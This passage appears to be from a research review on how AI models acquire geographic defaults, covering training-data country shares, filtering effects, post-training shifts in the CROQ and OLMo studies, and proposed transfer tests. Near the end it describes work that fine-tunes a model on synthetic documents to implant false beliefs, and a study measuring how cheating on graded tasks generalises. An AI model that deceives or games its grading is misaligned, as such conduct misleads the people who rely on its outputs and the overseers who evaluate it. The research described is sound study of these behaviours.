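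Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For a hypothetical set of 100 pictures, the score is 1 if all are identical and 100 if no two have anything in common. If 70 are copies of one brick house and 30 are copies of a completely different concrete house, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3 and the score is 1.84. The set counts as slightly fewer than two distinct pictures because one house appears more often than the other.

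Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the rank correlation was only 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp. For example, Re-LAION's sample has 715 pictures of Norwegian roads, with a variety score of 8.8, and 274 of Mexican roads, with a score of 14.0. Most of the Norwegian pictures show roads through scenery, while the Mexican ones also include people and cars, and their captions often mention police and migrants. Mexico's higher score may partly reflect news photographs in which the road is incidental, so it doesn't mean that a model would learn more about Mexican roads.

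Stable Diffusion 1.3 loses much of the variety in the data. On average, real pictures of a subject in a given country had a Vendi score 2.7 times as high as the model's pictures of the same subject and country. The prompts named the country, so the comparison concerns how the model depicts places.

### The pictures whose captions name no place

All the country shares above describe a minority of the data, because most captions name no place. Captions without a place make up 55.1 per cent of the sample in Re-LAION, 57.6 per cent in DataComp and 58.0 per cent in Conceptual Captions. The proportion is highest for indoor scenes, at about 83 per cent for kitchen captions and 85 per cent for living-room captions in Re-LAION.

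Pictures whose captions name no place matter most for a default. An auditor's prompt "a kitchen" is much closer to "Kitchen and dining space", a caption in the paper that names no place, than to "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary". A model may learn what a Canadian kitchen looks like from pictures with captions like the Calgary one, and learn what to draw when the prompt names no country from pictures whose captions don't name a place either.

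The unplaced pictures could also greatly change the overall shares. The table shows the lowest and highest possible North American shares, calculated from Re-LAION's figures. The lowest assumes that none of the unplaced pictures are North American, and the highest assumes that all of them are.

| Subject | Captions with no place | North American share of located captions | Possible North American share of all pictures |
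|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 16.8% | 32.1% | 27–44% |
| House | 37.1% | 22.0% | 14–51% |
| Car | 66.8% | 47.1% | 16–82% |
| Kitchen | 83.0% | 57.2% | 10–93% |
| Living room | 84.8% | 48.9% | 7–92% |

For hotels, the located captions are a fair guide. For kitchens, they can't establish even whether most pictures are North American.

Reporting bias gives some reason to expect the unplaced pictures to be more American than the located ones. An American shop selling kitchens to Americans has little reason to mention the country, while a travel writer in Morocco has a reason to. But many unplaced pictures may be stock photographs or computer drawings with no real location. One unplaced caption advertises a two-bedroom apartment for "$3285", and the dollar sign narrows down the country but doesn't identify it.

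Software that guesses a location from the picture alone is not yet accurate enough to place pictures whose captions give no location. Basu and colleagues tested one such model, GeoCLIP, on pictures whose captions gave the country. It got the country right for 40 per cent of houses and 20 per cent of kitchens, and the continent right for 74 and 50 per cent. An auditor could instead have people from several countries label a random sample of 400 kitchen pictures whose captions give no location. Many would be impossible to place, but the auditor would learn more about the default from the rest than from another million captions that do give a location.

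### Locating text

Most web text also lacks a stated location, so researchers use indirect evidence. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated that 18.7 per cent of documents in Common Crawl contain information such as an address or coordinates.

Language is the easiest feature of training data to count. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that English makes up 42.08 per cent of a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, with Russian second at 6.48 per cent. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared the Common Crawl share of each of CROQ's 24 languages with the number of different countries that models mentioned when answering in it, and found a rank correlation of 0.84. Answers to English prompts mentioned 157 countries on average, and answers to Amharic prompts mentioned 38.

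The correlation is good evidence that a language with more web text gets a wider range of answers, but it doesn't explain why Japan or the United States leads the list. It may also have other causes, since the languages with the most web text tend to be official in more countries and to be the ones models handle best. In some of the smaller languages, models also answered more questions without naming a country, which automatically lowers the count of countries.

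Server location is another clue. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports the server locations of 175,000 random addresses from C4, a filtered English version of Common Crawl. Servers in the United States held 51.3 per cent of the pages. India had 3.4 per cent as many, or about 1.7 per cent of the total. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* mistakenly gives 3.4 per cent as India's share of the whole. Pakistan and Nigeria each have tens of millions of English speakers, but each had less than a thousandth as many pages as the United States.

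*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports the same pattern for 100,000 web addresses from each of five corpora. Most of the pages were on American servers, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. But a newspaper in Lagos may rent space in an American data centre, so these figures probably overstate the American share of writers.

Web addresses that end in a country code, such as .ca for Canada, avoid the data-centre problem but cover few sites. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) uses them to place Common Crawl pages and therefore drops every .com site, which removes a large part of the American web because few American businesses use .us.

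For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites with English text, used software to find place names on them, and assigned each site to the country its page mentioned most. This identified a country for 63.2 per cent of the sites, compared with 10.4 per cent using the country codes in web addresses. In a hand check of 200 pages, about 79 per cent of sites with a detected country were based in, or came from, the one they mentioned most. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia. The method can't place sites without an "about" page, including many forums and news archives.

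Spelling gives a rougher estimate. According to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, American forms make up 75 per cent of the spellings in C4 that differ between American and British English, and 67 per cent of the differing vocabulary. The American share of spellings was 73 to 87 per cent in six pretraining corpora, and American forms made up 76 per cent of the matches in 21 post-training datasets. Both C4 figures are well above the 51 per cent of its pages on American servers, partly because the count recognises only two varieties and many writers in other countries use American spelling. A page's spelling is better evidence of how a model will spell than of which emergency number it will give.

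These methods locate a page's author or server, but a default may depend more on the places the text discusses. For example, a travel site based in Ohio may have many pages about Japan.

### How filtering changes the mix

Developers filter out much of the data they collect, and the filters affect countries differently. Lucy and colleagues ran ten common filters on pages from websites whose locations they had identified. Some scored writing quality, and others checked whether a page was in English. Several tended to give pages from Asia low scores. One English detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

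The detectors penalised some English pages for containing foreign names and others for including a translation beside the English. Topic also mattered, since 29 per cent of the Eastern Asian sites were in a cluster about products and equipment that the filters scored low. But Asian pages scored lowest on every English detector even after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

Each text filter has a modest effect. Google DeepMind's quality rules for its Gopher model removed 31 per cent of Eastern Asian pages and 26 per cent of Northern European ones. If the two regions start with 100 pages each, they end with 69 and 74, so Eastern Asia loses about 7 per cent relative to Northern Europe. Several filters in a row could have a larger effect, but the researchers tested each one separately.

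Image filters discard far more. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied the filter behind DataComp, which uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption. The filter keeps the top 30 per cent of 12.8 billion pairs, and LAION's developers used a similar one. The study found that the filter was more likely to keep data related to Western countries, and that in some cases it discarded a larger share of groups that were already rare. CLIP learned from English captions, which probably helps explain the preference.

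Website owners also affect the mix by blocking the programs that collect pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) traced 118 million articles by state-funded or state-run media in FineWeb, an open set of training text. Because the outlets are known, each article can be reliably matched to a country. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 per cent of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump in that share began in late 2024, when independent publishers opted out of collection and the number of their pages fell several-fold.

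All the British, Canadian and Australian pages in the collection come from independent outlets, and all the Russian, Chinese and Singaporean ones come from controlled outlets. The opt-outs therefore shift this part of the data from the first group of countries towards the second. State media supplied only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, too few to change a model's default in English. They matter more in small languages, where they supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones.

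### From correlation to cause

Most of the evidence that links defaults to data is correlational, including CROQ's 0.84 and the finding that Stable Diffusion favours some of the countries most common in LAION. The closest match is for GPT-NeoX. Schwöbel and colleagues found that its probabilities for country names are near the countries' frequencies in its training data. That comparison is persuasive for a base model, but large economies and widely spoken languages could influence both the data and developers' later choices.

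The three English caption collections share 12 of their 15 most common countries, but this is weak evidence that any large collection would look the same, because Re-LAION and DataComp both came from Common Crawl and passed through CLIP filters. It is also hard to isolate the effect of the data by comparing models trained on different datasets, because the models usually differ in size, design and post-training too.

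Retraining on altered data is the strongest test, since the researcher can keep everything else the same. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did this in *No Filter* with SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They trained one version only on pictures with English captions and another on pictures from the whole web, with the other captions translated into English. Each version processed 10 billion pairs, and they trained it three times from different random starting points. The table gives the average accuracy.

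| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Training on the global data improved results on the three geographically varied tests and worsened them on ImageNet, and all four differences were statistically significant. The gap in accuracy between household items from the richest and poorest homes also narrowed, from 32.5 to 27.4 points. Only the training data differed, so it caused these changes. In one example, the English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. This resembles a default because the wrong answer was a more familiar place.

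Early training data also had lasting effects. Models that began with English captions still did worse on the geographically varied tests after further training on global data. Models that began with global data could match the English-only models on ImageNet after brief training on English captions.

*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) uses a similar design. The researchers translated the captions in a crawl of 128 million images into English, filtered the crawl again and trained a CLIP model on the filtered data. For text, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

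None of these experiments measured which country a model assumes for an open prompt. SigLIP recognises images but doesn't generate them, and a model's favourable opinion of a government doesn't show which location it defaults to. A direct test would train several copies of a small image generator on photographs of houses whose countries are known. One copy would train on Kenyan houses with "in Kenya" in the captions, and another on the same photographs with those words deleted. If only the second copy generated more Kenyan houses for the prompt "a house", photographs without a country in the caption would be the likely source of the default.

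### What outsiders can learn about closed datasets

Basu and colleagues couldn't profile the data behind DALL-E or Imagen, because OpenAI and Google haven't released it. The researchers expect some overlap with the open collections but can't say how far their results apply. A developer can run the same analysis privately, since the code is public.

Companies have sometimes published the share of each language in their training data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* collects figures of about 93 per cent English for GPT-3 and 90 per cent for Llama 2 and Claude 2. These models are several years old, and the figures don't show how much of the English came from the United States, India or Nigeria.

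The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers must list the kinds of data, the main public datasets and the internet domains that supplied the most crawled content, but they don't have to give a count by country.

An auditor can still use such a summary. If it lists LAION or Common Crawl, the published profiles of those collections apply to part of the training data. She can also match each listed domain to a location, which works for a national newspaper or an estate agent but not for a photo-sharing site with users everywhere. The list won't include the captions, so she can't tell how many pictures of kitchens have captions that name no place, or which countries those pictures came from.

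## Finding the stage of training at which a default appears

An auditor can look for the stage at which a default appears by putting the same questions to a model before and after a stage of training. If the base model's answers are spread over many countries and the finished assistant keeps answering Japan, post-training probably caused the default. Counting the countries in a dataset is less informative because it doesn't show which of them a model will favour.

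Several developers of open models publish both the base model and the post-trained version, but few publish the versions in between. The main exception is the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI. For OLMo 3, anyone can download the base model, the fine-tuning data, and the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning.

### Getting a base model to answer

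A base model only continues text, so it may follow "What is the emergency phone number?" with another question, as if it were writing a list of them. An auditor can instead give it an unfinished sentence, such as "The emergency phone number is", or put a few answered questions before the new one so that the model continues the pattern.

The examples shouldn't hint at a place. Mor-Lan and colleagues used three facts that are true everywhere: the sum of two and two, the largest ocean and the planet closest to the Sun. They translated these into the language of each question, then gave them to the base models as continuous text and to the post-trained models as earlier turns of a conversation.

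Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave their base models four examples. Two were neutral, and the answers in the other two began with "I'll choose" and a country. These answers taught the models to choose a place but also suggested particular places. The researchers therefore counted any reply that repeated an example country as unanswered, which removes some genuine choices of those countries along with the copies.

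Some tests fail on base models without an obvious sign. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave models descriptions of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably, with A or B as the answer. Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.0004, so its preference between them means almost nothing. Bladon and Bent also warn that a neutral score from a base model may only mean that the test didn't bring out a preference.

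### Before and after post-training in CROQ

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked twelve post-trained models and their base models CROQ's 1,320 English questions. The table covers the eight post-trained models that aren't from the OLMo family. It shows how many replies mention Japan and how many mention the United States, before and after post-training.

| Model | Japan | United States | Countries named | Normalized entropy |
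|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 | 147 → 150 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
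| Qwen 2.5 32B | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 | 142 → 118 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 |

Post-training increased references to Japan in all eight models. It increased references to the United States in only four, and reduced them in all three Qwen models. The researchers' conclusion that post-training sharply increases references to both countries in every family is therefore true only of Japan.

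The raw counts are also biased towards the post-trained models, because the base models left far more questions unanswered (243 on average, compared with 13). With post-training, mentions of Japan per 100 answered questions rose on average from about 14 to 26, roughly level with the United States, which fell from about 28 to 26.

After post-training, mentions of China rose in all three Qwen models, from 32 to 310 in the smallest, and fell in the other five models. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is Chinese, so post-training may have favoured its home country. But in the model from Mistral, a French company, mentions of France fell from 41 to 18 while mentions of the United States quadrupled.

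### The stages of OLMo

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also tested the OLMo models after supervised fine-tuning but before any later training. The "Think" model is a version of OLMo 3 that reasons at length before answering and starts from the same base model as the ordinary version. The table gives mentions of each country per 100 answered questions, calculated from the published counts.

| Model and stage | Unanswered | Japan | United States | Countries named | Normalized entropy |
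|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 608 | 5 | 26 | 114 | 0.74 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 85 | 32 | 17 | 145 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 41 | 37 | 13 | 124 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, fine-tuned | 88 | 37 | 17 | 121 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, final | 200 | 34 | 26 | 127 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 109 | 5 | 8 | 102 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | 252 | 12 | 49 | 151 | 0.63 |
| OLMo 2 7B, final | 53 | 13 | 45 | 158 | 0.64 |
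| OLMo 2 32B, base | 155 | 5 | 19 | 88 | 0.77 |
| OLMo 2 32B, fine-tuned | 33 | 28 | 30 | 151 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 2 32B, final | 44 | 17 | 29 | 161 | 0.71 |

Most of the shift came with supervised fine-tuning in all four models, but it didn't always favour the same country. In OLMo 3, fine-tuning made Japan the leading country, and the share for the United States fell. In OLMo 2 7B, it turned a narrow lead for the United States into a wide one.

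Later training changed less. Entropy fell slightly further in OLMo 3 7B and rose in the other three models. OLMo 2 32B regained half of the entropy it had lost, and its mentions of Japan dropped from 28 to 17 per 100.

The OLMo 3 base model is an unreliable baseline because it left 46 per cent of the questions unanswered. Its figures may describe only the questions it could easily assign to a place.

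### Naming more countries but spreading them less evenly

Post-training raised the number of countries named in ten of the twelve models, yet normalized entropy fell in eleven. (The paper reports a fall in all twelve, but Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.70 to 0.71.) An invented example shows how both can happen. The last column, e^H, is the number of equally common countries that would have the same entropy H before normalizing.

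| Invented distribution | Countries named | Normalized entropy | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries with 20% each | 5 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Two with 40% each, eight with 2.5% each | 10 | 0.64 | 4.4 |
| Five with 18% each, ten with 1% each | 15 | 0.74 | 7.4 |

If post-training moves a model from the first row to the second, the model names twice as many countries, but most of its answers name just two of them. Normalized entropy also falls if the model moves from the first row to the third, even though its answers become more varied. This is because normalizing divides by the logarithm of the number of countries named, and that number triples.

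CROQ's scores seem to be normalized this way, because some are too high for a fixed list of all the world's countries. If so, an auditor can recover the effective number of countries by raising the number of countries named to the power of the normalized entropy. The effective number fell in nine of the twelve models, for example from about 39 to 25 in Mistral 7B. It rose in both Gemma models and in OLMo 2 32B, which went from about 31 to 37. Post-training usually concentrated the answers, though less uniformly than the published scores suggest.

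### Listing answers in LocQA

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen base models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised B_US, the excess of American answers over what overlap would produce, in every model family. Larger models also had higher B_US, both before and after post-training. But the distortion between countries that share a language, measured as the average distance of B_R from 1, tended to fall.

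The researchers attribute both changes to the number of answers in each reply. They suggest that a base model gives an answer for one locale, while a post-trained model lists several to be more helpful and adds the United States as a point of comparison. They found that post-training raised the number of distinct valid answers per question in every model, and that this increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the rise in B_US.

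Suppose a model gets ten questions in Hebrew, for which LocQA has one locale, Israel, and the Israeli and American answers always differ. These figures are invented:

| | Israeli answer only | Both answers | American answer only | B_US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Post-trained model | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |

B_US triples, although the number of replies that fail an Israeli user falls from two to one.

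Some correlation is expected, because any reply that contains the American answer raises B_US, and a reply with more answers is more likely to contain it. The correlation of 0.95 is still good evidence that listing accounts for most of the rise, but it doesn't explain why the added country is so often the United States. LocQA's judge couldn't record other foreign countries, so they may have been added as often as the United States.

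The evidence that listing also reduces distortion within a language is weaker. The correlation was 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.146). The mechanism is plausible, though, since a reply that covers Mexico, Spain and Peru favours none of them as strongly as a reply that covers only Spain favours Spain.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests that training on human feedback may push models towards giving the whole range of reasonable answers to the extent that users prefer such replies, and calls for more study. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) offers a way to measure this tendency directly, by having a judge model label each reply to a contested question as yes, no or both. An auditor could similarly label replies as local only, American only or both.

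Listing can't explain the concentration in CROQ, because those prompts told the model to be brief and choose a place. So the two audits probably found different effects of post-training. It makes models include the American answer more often when they can list countries, and choose the same few places more often when they have to pick one. This would also explain why the American score rose throughout LocQA, while mentions of the United States rose in only half of the eight CROQ pairs in the first table.

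### Effects that can look like post-training

The prompt format may account for some of the difference. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues checked this by giving three post-trained OLMo models the prompt they had written for base models. The United States and Japan stayed prominent, and the 32B model changed less than the two 7B models. The format therefore affects the numbers, especially in small models, but doesn't cause the two countries' prominence.

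Answer length is harder to rule out. A longer reply can name more countries, and CROQ's judge recorded up to five. An auditor could score only the first country in each reply, or limit base and post-trained models to the same reply length.

A base model may also have already learned from assistants. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Qwen 2.5's developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. The three Qwen base models had some of the lowest entropy scores among base models in CROQ. Picking up an assistant's habits could explain those scores, but so could ordinary differences in web data. Bladon and Bent suspected a similar problem with GLM 4, whose base model behaved unlike the other six they tested, and left it out of their main claim about base models.

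### Who writes the fine-tuning examples

If supervised fine-tuning creates the default, an auditor can look for its source in the example answers. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 1.5 million prompts from the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3. About 12 per cent had cultural content, compared with 65 per cent of documents in a multilingual web dataset. Mathematics supplied 42 per cent of the fine-tuning prompts. The model's habits on cultural questions may therefore depend on about 180,000 examples, few enough that a handful of sources could influence them.

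The researchers tagged only the prompts, assuming that a prompt with cultural content will get a cultural answer. But an example that teaches a default names a place only in its answer, as when a question about traditional dances in general is answered with Japanese ones. Since the data is public, someone could search the answers for countries that the prompts don't mention.

Many of the example answers used in fine-tuning come from other language models, which could pass on their own preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. They then asked the models about contested topics. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points,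 mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the share in favour of immigration by 15. The researchers suspect that WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides.

The same could happen with countries, but nobody has shown it. An auditor could put CROQ's questions to the models that wrote OLMo's example answers and see whether Japan leads in their answers too.

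Spelling is a rough clue to the influence of a dataset's writers, human or model. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* examined British and American variants in 21 post-training datasets. The American share ranged from 65 per cent in Databricks Dolly 15k, which Databricks employees wrote, to 90 per cent in WizardLM EvolInstruct v2, most of which a language model generated. Two datasets can't establish that synthetic data is more American.

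The developer's home country may also matter. Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with their chat versions. In six, post-training moved the model's view of China in the direction they expected given the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. A split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance one time in eight, so the count is suggestive at best. Siding with China in a dispute is also different from setting a story there, although Qwen 2.5 did both more often after post-training.

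Other work suggests that post-training does not shift all models in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to put cultural norms ahead of a user's personal preferences, but made Llama and Qwen models less likely to do so.

### What preference training adds

The OLMo results in CROQ suggest that preference training and reinforcement learning matter less than supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues found much the same for opinions. They trained fine-tuned models on a standard preference dataset with three different methods. The models' positions mostly changed little, although the largest shift in the three topics they tabulate was 27 percentage points. They attribute the weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position. When they built pairs whose answers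 took different positions, preference training did change the models' positions.

That explanation also applies to places. If both answers in a pair describe Japanese dances, a rater's preference between them gives the model no information about which country to choose.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) examined the reward model (the model that scores answers during training) used to train a chatbot called Starling. The reward model gave higher scores to replies in which the assistant claimed to be from a Western, English-speaking country, and its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup survey of Americans. But Starling didn't adopt this ranking, and its own stayed close to those of other models built on the same base. The researchers suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during preference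 training, so the reward model's ranking had no chance to take effect.

The same study found that post-training as a whole moved models towards American opinion. On 245 survey questions, the gap between Llama 2's agreement with Americans and with Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points after post-training. Its agreement with Nigerians went from 2.5 points higher than with Americans to 3.5 points lower. Its agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, didn't change significantly. The developer never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so the effect of each stage can't be measured separately.

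Some habits do appear at preference training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The Think version of OLMo 3 32B went through the same stages without acquiring this preference. Its training pairs were ranked by the quality of reasoning, not the assistant's conduct, so the content of the data seems to matter more than the method.

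Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested OLMo 3 7B at all four stages of training with 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They sampled each prompt 30 times and counted it as biased if one answer made up more than 65 per cent of the replies. They then reworded the request in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to test whether the same answer recurred. They called a bias "deep" if it persisted after the rewording and "shallow" if it didn't.

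| Stage | Biased prompts | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 35.8% | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 46.2% | not listed | not listed |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Here too, supervised fine-tuning added more than any other single stage, but the later stages together added nearly as much. Almost all the growth was in shallow biases. Most deep biases were already present in the base model. The fine-tuned model's deepest biases matched the base model's top answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for its shallowest.

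The prompts aren't specifically about places, and they all derive from OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples, which makes an effect of fine-tuning easier to find. Still, "choose a random butterfly" is close to CROQ's "choose yourself the place". CROQ's Japanese default may be shallow, so that a different request, such as one for a dance to teach at a local school, would produce other countries. An auditor can test this by rewording CROQ's questions in the same way.

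Controlled training gives the clearest evidence that supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning can each install a default. Dierking and colleagues used each method to train models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and all three made that side the default. With supervised fine-tuning, the chosen side dominated within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect also spread to family and work questions that the researchers had kept out of training, and from multiple-choice questions to free answers. The training data always favoured the chosen side, except in some reinforcement learning runs where the researchers flipped 25 or 45 per cent of the preference labels. Real post-training combines many aims, so its effects may be weaker.

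Two other designs would help separate the effect of the training stage from the effect of the data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses cross-tuning, which fine-tunes two base models separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. Biases that group by dataset probably come from the fine-tuning data, and biases that group by base model probably come from pretraining. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varies the order of the training methods and the proportion of data that favours one group at each stage.

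The OLMo models are well suited to testing where a geographic default comes from. A researcher could fine-tune the OLMo 2 7B base model on OLMo 3's examples and the OLMo 3 base model on OLMo 2's, then ask both models CROQ's questions. If the OLMo 3 examples made the older model favor Japan too, the examples would be the cause. She could then add preference pairs that differ only in the country and measure how many it takes to change the default to another country.

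## Testing whether fine-tuning changes a model's assumptions or only its wording

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the shift in the OLMo models' defaults, so developers might use more of it to move a default to another country. Suppose an Australian company fine-tunes an assistant on 2,000 short questions that name no country, each with an Australian answer. The assistant now gives 000 as the emergency number and writes the day before the month. But none of the questions was about gardening, so the company still doesn't know whether someone in Perth who asks what to plant in April will get advice for autumn, which is the season there, or for spring, which is the season in the United States.

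The surface hypothesis is that fine-tuning changed only the model's answers to certain types of question. Under the world-model hypothesis, fine-tuning changed the implicit world model, which is the set of connected assumptions about where and when things happen that a model applies across tasks without being told. The two hypotheses predict the same answers on the trained questions but different answers elsewhere.

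| Prompt | In the training data? | Surface hypothesis predicts | World-model hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the emergency number? | Yes | 000 | 000 |
| When does the school year start? | No | August or September | January or February |
| What should I plant in April? | No | Spring vegetables | Autumn vegetables |
| Describe an ordinary house | No | Wooden siding, a basement | A verandah, a corrugated-iron roof |
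| Write a story about Christmas Day | No | Snow | A hot afternoon |

Fine-tuning will probably change more than a model's wording but not all of its geographic assumptions. For example, training on emergency numbers might also change the number the model gives for reporting a burglary, have a weak effect on when it assumes the tax year starts, and have no effect on what it assumes in a Christmas story. The auditor should therefore include held-out questions that range from closely to distantly related to the training data.

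### The transfer ratio

One number can summarise how far the change spread:

transfer ratio = change on held-out topics / change on trained topics

Suppose American answers fall from 70 to 15 per cent on the trained topics and from 60 to 52 per cent on the held-out ones (all the figures for this company are invented). The ratio of the held-out fall to the trained fall is 8/55, or 0.15. A ratio near 0 fits the surface hypothesis, and one near 1 fits the world-model hypothesis. The questions on trained topics should be new, because a model can memorise the training examples.

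The ratio can mislead when the two starting levels differ. If American answers on the held-out topics had fallen from 12 to 4 per cent, the fall would still be 8 points and the ratio 0.15, even though two-thirds of the American answers would have gone. Dividing each fall by its starting level before taking the ratio corrects for this, and gives 0.17 in the earlier example and 0.85 in this one. The auditor should therefore report the starting levels too.

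The ratio is also imprecise when the change is small. With 400 independent held-out answers before training and another 400 after, an 8-point fall has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.27.

American answers can become less common without Australian ones replacing them, because the model may have started to ask which country the user means, or to choose Japan. The auditor should therefore calculate a second ratio from the rise in Australian answers. She also needs a control model, fine-tuned on the same number of examples, none of which involve place, because any fine-tuning can change how a model answers. If American answers on held-out topics fall 5 points in the control, only 3 points of the 8-point fall come from the Australian content.

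### A battery of tests

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built tests that adapt well to assumptions about places. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false statements, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and then measured how deeply the model held each belief. One method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the false statement as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

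The first tests should cover topics that the training left out. Slocum and colleagues used tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The document-trained model used the false temperature in all three, though it applied obviously false facts less consistently. For the Australian assistant, similar tasks would be writing a year's gardening calendar, choosing when a shop should display winter coats, and estimating a family's yearly heating bill.

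The variety of the documents was a main reason the beliefs spread. The company might therefore change the model's assumptions more by training it on letters, recipes and news stories set in Australia than on 2,000 short answers. But a geographic default is a connected set of beliefs, and Slocum and colleagues, who implanted isolated facts, caution that larger, connected sets may behave differently.

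Next, the auditor changes the language and the format. More transfer across languages isn't always better. A prompt in Greek shouldn't get an Australian answer just because the training made Australia the default in English. The formats should include multiple choice, free answers, stories and code, such as a web form with a date field.

Multiple-choice results alone would overstate how well models apply local customs. *The Culture Within* tested three open models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present (the documented custom is to open it later). When given the country and two options, the models chose the documented behaviour 76 to 87 per cent of the time, but when they had to write the advice themselves, they recommended it only 58 to 75 per cent of the time.

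The third test is a longer conversation, since a default may hold for one question and disappear after ten turns about something else. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. The document-trained models mostly kept to it and often argued back, while models given it only in a system prompt often abandoned it.

The auditor should also vary the system prompt, because a model can learn a behaviour that appears mainly in the setting where it was trained. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned under a prompt that gave them a character, such as a playful mentor. When the researchers first trained the model to respond under that prompt as it normally would, the effects of later training spread much more widely. For cheating on graded tasks, the gap used to measure how much the behaviour stayed in its training setting shrank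 from 18.5 points to about zero. The study isn't about places, but it suggests that fine-tuning under the prompt "You serve customers in Australia" may change little for users who don't get that prompt.

In the fourth group of tests, something in the context conflicts with the trained default. Slocum and colleagues counted it as success when a model kept its belief under pressure, but a geographic default should give way. If the user says she lives in Canada, the model should immediately stop giving Australian answers.

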